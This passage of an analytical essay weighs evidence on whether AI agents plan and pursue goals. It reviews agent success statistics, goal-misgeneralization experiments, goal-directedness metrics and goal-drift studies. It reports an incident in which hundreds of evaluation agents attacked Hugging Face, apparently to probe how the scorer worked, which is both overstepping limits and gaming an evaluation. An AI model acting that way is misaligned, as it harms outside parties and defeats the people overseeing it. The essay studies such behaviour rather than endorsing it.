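Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% that involved launching them, and 25% that involved writing code for inference (running trained models). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, describes the last figure as a 75% failure rate, but agents may have completed some of those tasks with human help.

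Such large differences make the improvement since March hard to interpret. Suppose that agents' success rates stay fixed at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on inference coding. If researchers at first delegate only inference coding and later make monitoring 39% of the mix, the overall success rate rises from 25% to 46%, which is nearly as large as the reported gain on two-to-four-hour tasks.

The real change was surely less extreme, but the September report found that monitoring was among the uses that had grown notably since January. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that stronger models or better choices about what to delegate could explain the trend. Running October's agents on the tasks from March would separate the two explanations.

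The classifier adds some uncertainty. For the September figures, OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was unclear, and nobody knows whether agents did better or worse on those. A task can also look finished when it isn't. For example, The Rundown AI reports that on October 7, a day after releasing a set of results from an internal model, OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and other work that depended on it.

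Anthropic's figures have similar problems. It estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, where leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Claude provided some of the ratings behind that estimate. Naam notes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that Anthropic reported no cases in which the model did such work fully autonomously.

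METR then spent 11 weeks examining how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees who used the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR drew this figure from informal polls and interviews. Since October 2025, Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast as before.

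These two numbers measure different things, and a researcher who works faster may still have to wait for computing time, but the gap is a reason not to treat staff estimates as measurements of progress. METR judged that AI caused most of the speed-up, but it had no comparison group of similar teams working without AI. Outsiders also can't fully check its reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

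### Fifteen minutes or three hours

Naam estimated from OpenAI's September data that the 80% time horizon for real research tasks was roughly 15 minutes. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, agents succeeded without help only 86% of the time. On METR's benchmark, the 80% horizon for Claude Mythos Preview was about three hours.

The 15-minute figure is a single estimate for January to July. Naam adds that July alone looked similar, and treats this as a sign of slow progress. But OpenAI's report says that success rates generally rose over those months in several groups of tasks. Both can be right, because an 80% horizon depends mostly on short tasks and can stay the same while agents get much better at tasks they still fail more than half the time.

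In November, Naam estimated the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. The OpenAI figure was adjusted upward because some failures come from ambiguous or impossible requests and from faulty tools. It fits fairly well with OpenAI's claim that agents complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour tasks, since most of the difference comes from using an 80% success rate rather than 50%. If success declines as gradually as it did for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 2.7 hours.

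Naam also calculates that benchmarks imply an 80% horizon 33 times as long as the one at OpenAI. This comparison is less reliable because the benchmark figure is extrapolated from a general index of capabilities, as METR had not measured the newest models reliably. The two sets of human times also differ. METR's times are for skilled programmers in general, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's times assume such an expert, a tenfold correction would reduce the gap to about threefold. Real research is probably harder for agents than METR's tasks, but 33 is a poor estimate of the difference.

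### Six days without a test suite

The Bun agents had a million checks they could use to detect errors. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an outside test in which agents had no such checks. The team gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing to answer the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

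The team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs. The agents proposed some directions that the reviewers found impressive, but quickly dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious targets within the first day and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. Both runs ended with hours left and less than half of the model-use budget spent, although the agents could see how much remained and had been told to use it.

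The agents' automated reviews of their own work included many of the objections that the experts raised later. The agents had the time and money to try a different plan, but they added caveats to their existing findings and carried on, so the reviews hardly affected what they did next. This bears more directly on planning than a success rate does, because the third condition for planning requires that plans, and presumably the judgements about them, influence action.

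Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the questions. Giving the same questions and the same six days to researchers new to the project would show how much of the failure is due to the agents and how much to the deadline.

### An objective nobody had approved

Agents sometimes persist at something nobody wanted them to do. From July 11 to 13, 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. An investigation METR published on August 26 found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined the attack. METR inferred that their main aim was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. OpenAI later paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment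 while it strengthened its safeguards.

This record has an advantage over the success stories because OpenAI had no reason to select it as a flattering example and an outside organisation examined it. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for such work, although companies including OpenAI have given it free access to models.

This is weaker evidence about individual agents than 700 independent cases would be, because the agents were reading one another's messages and one agent's idea could spread to hundreds of others. Sinha and colleagues showed that models tend to repeat the kind of mistake already in their context, and something similar may happen with an objective. If so, the 700 agents are closer to one observation than to 700. About 500 of the agents that exchanged messages did not join the attack. Comparing what the two groups had read beforehand might show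 how the objective spread, although the comparison would be imperfect because nobody assigned the agents to read different messages.

Success is also weaker evidence of foresight when many agents are working. If each of 700 agents had a 0.1% chance of succeeding by trial and error, and they worked independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 50%. Communication probably raises that chance, because agents can copy whatever works for the others. A group can therefore achieve something that looks planned even though no member looked far ahead. The same caution applies to the 64 agents that rewrote Bun.

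The motive is also uncertain. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* describes the agents as trying to get better test scores, which goes slightly further than METR's inference. Either way, the objective came from an evaluation that scored them. The incident is therefore good evidence that agents can pursue an unapproved method for days, but much weaker evidence that they had an aim of their own that would outlast the evaluation. Establishing that would take separate tests of goal pursuit.

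The incidents also don't show how common this behaviour is. Telling the Future cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of cases in which their models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The figure comes without the number of runs, so the rate is unknown. If there were 50,000 cases, the rate would be one in a thousand over 50 million runs but one in ten over 500,000. The figure also seems to combine serious attacks with much smaller breaches.

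## How to tell whether an agent is pursuing a goal

Even a complete record of an agent's plan may not be enough to identify its goal. Suppose two agents plan the same route to the top right corner of a maze, where there is a piece of cheese. One agent's goal is to reach the cheese, and the other's is to reach the corner. Their plans and actions are identical as long as the cheese stays there, so an observer has to move it to find out which agent has which goal.

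In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested reward-trained agents in new situations. They call it goal misgeneralization when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but acts as if it had a goal other than the one training rewarded.

### The coin at the end of the level

Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, gets past enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end. It missed the coin slightly less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so it wasn't ignoring the coin completely.

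At least three goals fit what the agent did in training: get the coin, reach the wall, or move right. The agent's behavior when the coin is moved counts against the first but doesn't decide between the other two. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the end wall permeable, and the agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. Yet the network's critic, the part that estimates future reward and guides the policy's training, gave its highest values just in front of the wall. The same training produced a policy and a critic with different apparent goals, so the agent as a whole may not have a single goal.

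More varied training helps. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to follow the coin anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023) claims success for an agent that kept learning on the changed levels without access to its rewards there. But varied training only rules out the rival goals that its designers thought of. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, though nothing in its training had determined whether the goal was the colour or the shape.

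One objection is that "goal" is too strong a word for this, because a rule such as "move right and jump over whatever is in the way" produces the same behaviour without representing any outcome. Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't show that the agents had learned an internal optimization process. They propose a way to tell an agent from a device by comparing how well each explanation predicts the observed path. In a small grid, the method gave a policy that reliably went to the old location of its target a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. It gave a probability of 0.07 to a policy that had memorised one path and got lost when it started elsewhere. But a table that stored the right action for every square would also get 0.9999.

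### Editing the target in a maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for a goal inside one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in a 5 by 5 region at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right corner.

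About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers laid over the maze. In 11 of them, the high numbers followed the cheese. The researchers replaced the numbers in these channels with ones from a different maze and checked whether the agent's preferred move changed at the square where the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. The move changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. They then raised a single number in one channel, out of 32,768 at that stage of the network, and the agent often walked to the matching part of the maze instead of to the cheese.

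The edit worked worst for squares far from the usual path to the corner. In 13 by 13 mazes, editing one channel scored 0.647 and editing all 11 scored 0.695, on a scale based on the average probability of each step towards the chosen square. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either, so the network must also track the cheese in ways that the researchers hadn't found.

These results show that the network stores the location of a target, that its later layers act on it, and that the target can change without affecting the network's ability to get through mazes. It is less clear that the stored location is a goal. The channels may be part of how the network detects cheese, in which case editing them is much like adding cheese to the image. The mechanism that makes the network approach cheese would then be in later layers, which nobody edited. Two further results fit this reading.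 Subtracting the activation change caused by the cheese made the agent behave much as if there were no cheese, but adding that change a second time didn't strengthen its tendency to approach the cheese.

The network's choices also don't look much like planning. Mini and colleagues could predict whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. One was the straight-line distance to the cheese, which still mattered after they controlled for the number of steps. A planner should go by the number of steps, because cheese just behind a wall can be a long walk away. The researchers describe the network as pursuing several goals depending on context. That may be right, but such a description becomes harder to disprove as it allows more contexts. In some mazes, the agent went to neither the cheese nor the corner.

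### Measuring goals by prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better an observer can predict an agent's actions by assuming a particular goal than by guessing at random. They write the goal as a utility function $U$, which says how good each outcome is, and construct a family of imaginary agents $\pi_\beta$ that pursue it. With $\beta = 0$ the imaginary agent acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best action more and more reliably. For an agent with policy $\pi$ in a Markov decision process, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is

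$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln \frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right]$$

where $|A|$ is the number of available actions and the average is over what the real agent does. The name comes from the imaginary agents, each of which is as random as it can be for its level of success.

In their example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting imaginary agent does the same, and its average log probability is $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 = -0.50$. Random guessing averages $-0.69$, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. Scores are lower for goals that are easier to reach. When the researchers enlarged the goal region in a grid from one square to four, the best policy's score fell because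 more policies would have ended up there anyway.

MEG depends on the situations in which someone measures it. On CoinRun's training levels, "get the coin" and "reach the end" predict the same actions, so they would get the same score. The table of stored values at the fork would also get a high score, since MEG ignores how an agent arrives at its choices. Because $\beta$ can be negative, a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues add that the result depends on which outcomes the observer considers. Any agent that always responds to a given situation in the same way is perfectly goal-directed towards producing its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would be pointless.

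Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like these that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. Goals can always be made more specific. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin, and a mouse may want cheese now or cheese in general. They also point out that MEG assumes a single agent. If two mice respond to each other, the calculation soon becomes intractable. This would be a serious problem in cases like the attack on Hugging Face, where hundreds of agents were exchanging messages.

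Which goal we attribute to an agent isn't simply up to the observer, even though no formula can pick out the one true goal from every possible description. For example, "get the coin" and "move right" predict different actions once the coin moves, and the agent's behaviour then favours one of them. If two goals would never lead to different actions in any situation the agent could meet, it hardly matters which one we say it has.

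### Measuring effort against ability

A low MEG score can mean that an agent isn't trying or that it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring a model's abilities first. They define goal-directedness as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{able}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

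where $R_\pi$ is what the model achieves, $R_{\text{random}}$ is what random choices achieve, and $R_{\text{able}}$ is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its abilities.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement is off by about 10%, but the model can measure as often as it likes. The researchers first separately ask it to estimate the height of one block and record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of that size and always picks the two blocks that seem tallest. The simulation gives $R_{\text{able}}$.

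With four blocks, a random tower averages 15 cm and the best possible one averages 17 cm. The other figures in this example are invented:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Random tower | 15.0 cm | 15.0 cm |
| Tower that its measured ability allows | 16.8 cm | 16.0 cm |
| Tower that it builds | 16.2 cm | 16.0 cm |
| Goal-directedness | 1.2 / 1.8 = 0.67 | 1.0 / 1.0 = 1.00 |

Model A builds taller towers, but Model B does as well as it can. The measure works only if models try harder on small jobs than on large ones, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. If Model A had also been careless when it estimated single blocks, its measured ability might have allowed a tower of only 16.4 cm, and the same 16.2 cm tower would have scored 0.86.

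Most of the models tested in spring 2025 scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All the models took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and started building anyway. A longer context didn't fully explain the shortfall, because the Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one at a time in a single context. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task.

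Developers may have trained these models to keep their answers short, so a model that stops measuring early could be faithfully pursuing a different goal rather than lacking drive. It may also not see how the parts of the task fit together, although most models appeared to, judging by the logs. The results exclude reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's replies, and today's agents may score quite differently.

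### Keeping a goal over time

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal as it works. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for it by having language models manage a simulated stock portfolio. The instructions set a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies in the portfolio, while emails and news articles pushed the models towards a competing one, such as profit. Their main score measures how much this pressure reduces the share of the budget that the agent invests in line with its goal. If the share is 80% without pressure and 60% with it, the drift is 0.2.

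With a plainly stated goal, drift ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit. Telling the agent to ignore everything else greatly reduced drift. It was harder for the agents to pursue one goal temporarily and then switch to another. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary goal. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch, although it sometimes failed to sell old ones.

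To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with filler of the same length, and the agents drifted much less. They then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with nonsense, and drift grew with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, much as models in the running-total task made more errors after seeing their own mistakes. But most of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant.

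If agents copy their own earlier actions, an agent that seems to stick to its goal may only be repeating its first few moves. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this. In the original test with emails and news, newer models such as GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B showed almost no drift over 30 steps. Each model then took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further in the same direction, and only GPT-5.1 held to the goal consistently in all the takeover tests.

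The researchers also had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed its instructions to call for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Claude that reasons before acting usually switched. If the researchers had run only the first test, Qwen3 would have appeared to follow its goal perfectly.

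There are other explanations for both results. A model that inherits 30 quarters of uncorrected decisions might reasonably infer that its employer is happy with them. In the reversal test, nobody announced the change, and the models that carried on may not have noticed it. Some of the drift came from unclear instructions, since GPT-5-mini stuck to its goal much better when explicitly told to reinvest the money in its existing shares. Preliminary tests in a simulated emergency room suggest that inherited drift depends heavily on the setting.

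An agent that appears to drift from its assigned goal may be pursuing another one. Arike and colleagues found that messages were most effective at drawing agents away from their goal when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value. An agent that gives up profit for lower emissions may be following that training, so the score measures only how well it keeps to the goal in its instructions.

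### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether models fail in the same way each time, as an agent with the wrong goal would, or in a different way each time. They run a model on each task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

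Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has an error-incoherence of 0. The CoinRun agent would have a low error-incoherence on levels where the coin has been moved, because it keeps making the same mistake.

Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions in multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Because harder tasks take longer, the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were less consistent, although they were about equally successful. Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions but somewhat less consistent on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. The researchers infer that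 failures of future AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The evidence that longer reasoning makes models' errors less consistent is fairly weak. When models had a larger reasoning budget, their errors became slightly more consistent, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. Models may instead reason longer because they are uncertain.

The two parts of the error also don't correspond neatly to having a wrong goal and having none. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question every time probably has a false belief, not a wrong goal. A model can also have a high error-incoherence because it is good at the task. For a single software test that an agent passes with probability $p$, the error is $1-p$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so the error-incoherence is $p$. An agent that passes 90% of the time scores 0.9, and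 one that always fails scores 0. An agent that tried to reach a forbidden goal in every run but succeeded in only half of them could also look incoherent if the researchers recorded only the outcome.

### What a convincing demonstration would need

**Researchers can change the goal while keeping the agent's ability fixed.** They should give the same agent a new goal in the same environment, with the same tools, and check whether its actions change to serve that goal. Otherwise, success may only show that the agent's habits happen to suit the original goal, as Qwen3's did in the share-trading test. Researchers should state the new goal clearly and check separately that the agent can achieve it, so that a failure probably means the agent isn't pursuing it. If a network takes no instructions, they can move the target away from everything that appeared with it in training.

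**One test is to block the agent's usual route.** An agent that pursues an outcome should look for another way to reach it, unlike the agent with the table, which got stuck at the wall. The alternative route should look unpromising at first, because otherwise the agent could find it just by preferring whatever seems closest to the target. The agent must also be able to follow that route when told to.

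**Another test is to find the agent's represented goal and alter it.** This might distinguish between goals that coincide in every situation tested, which observing behaviour can't do. The edit has to change what the agent seeks without changing what it perceives. In the maze network, the later layers would still represent where the cheese is, but the agent would head for something else. The Sokoban interventions don't meet this standard because they changed the agent's route to a target, not the target itself. After a successful edit, the agent should also find its way around new obstacles to the new goal, because a change in its next step alone could mean that the edit altered only that move.

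An agent with enough stored responses could pass all of these tests without choosing actions because of where they lead, and it might then fail in situations that those responses don't cover. Researchers can make this explanation less plausible by testing the agent on combinations of goals and obstacles that never occurred together in training, using too many combinations for it to have stored responses to them all. Showing that the agent has an accurate world model isn't enough, because the theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't establish whether the agent uses the model. The most direct check is to change the agent's internal prediction of where one action leads, without changing its goal, and see whether it chooses a different action.
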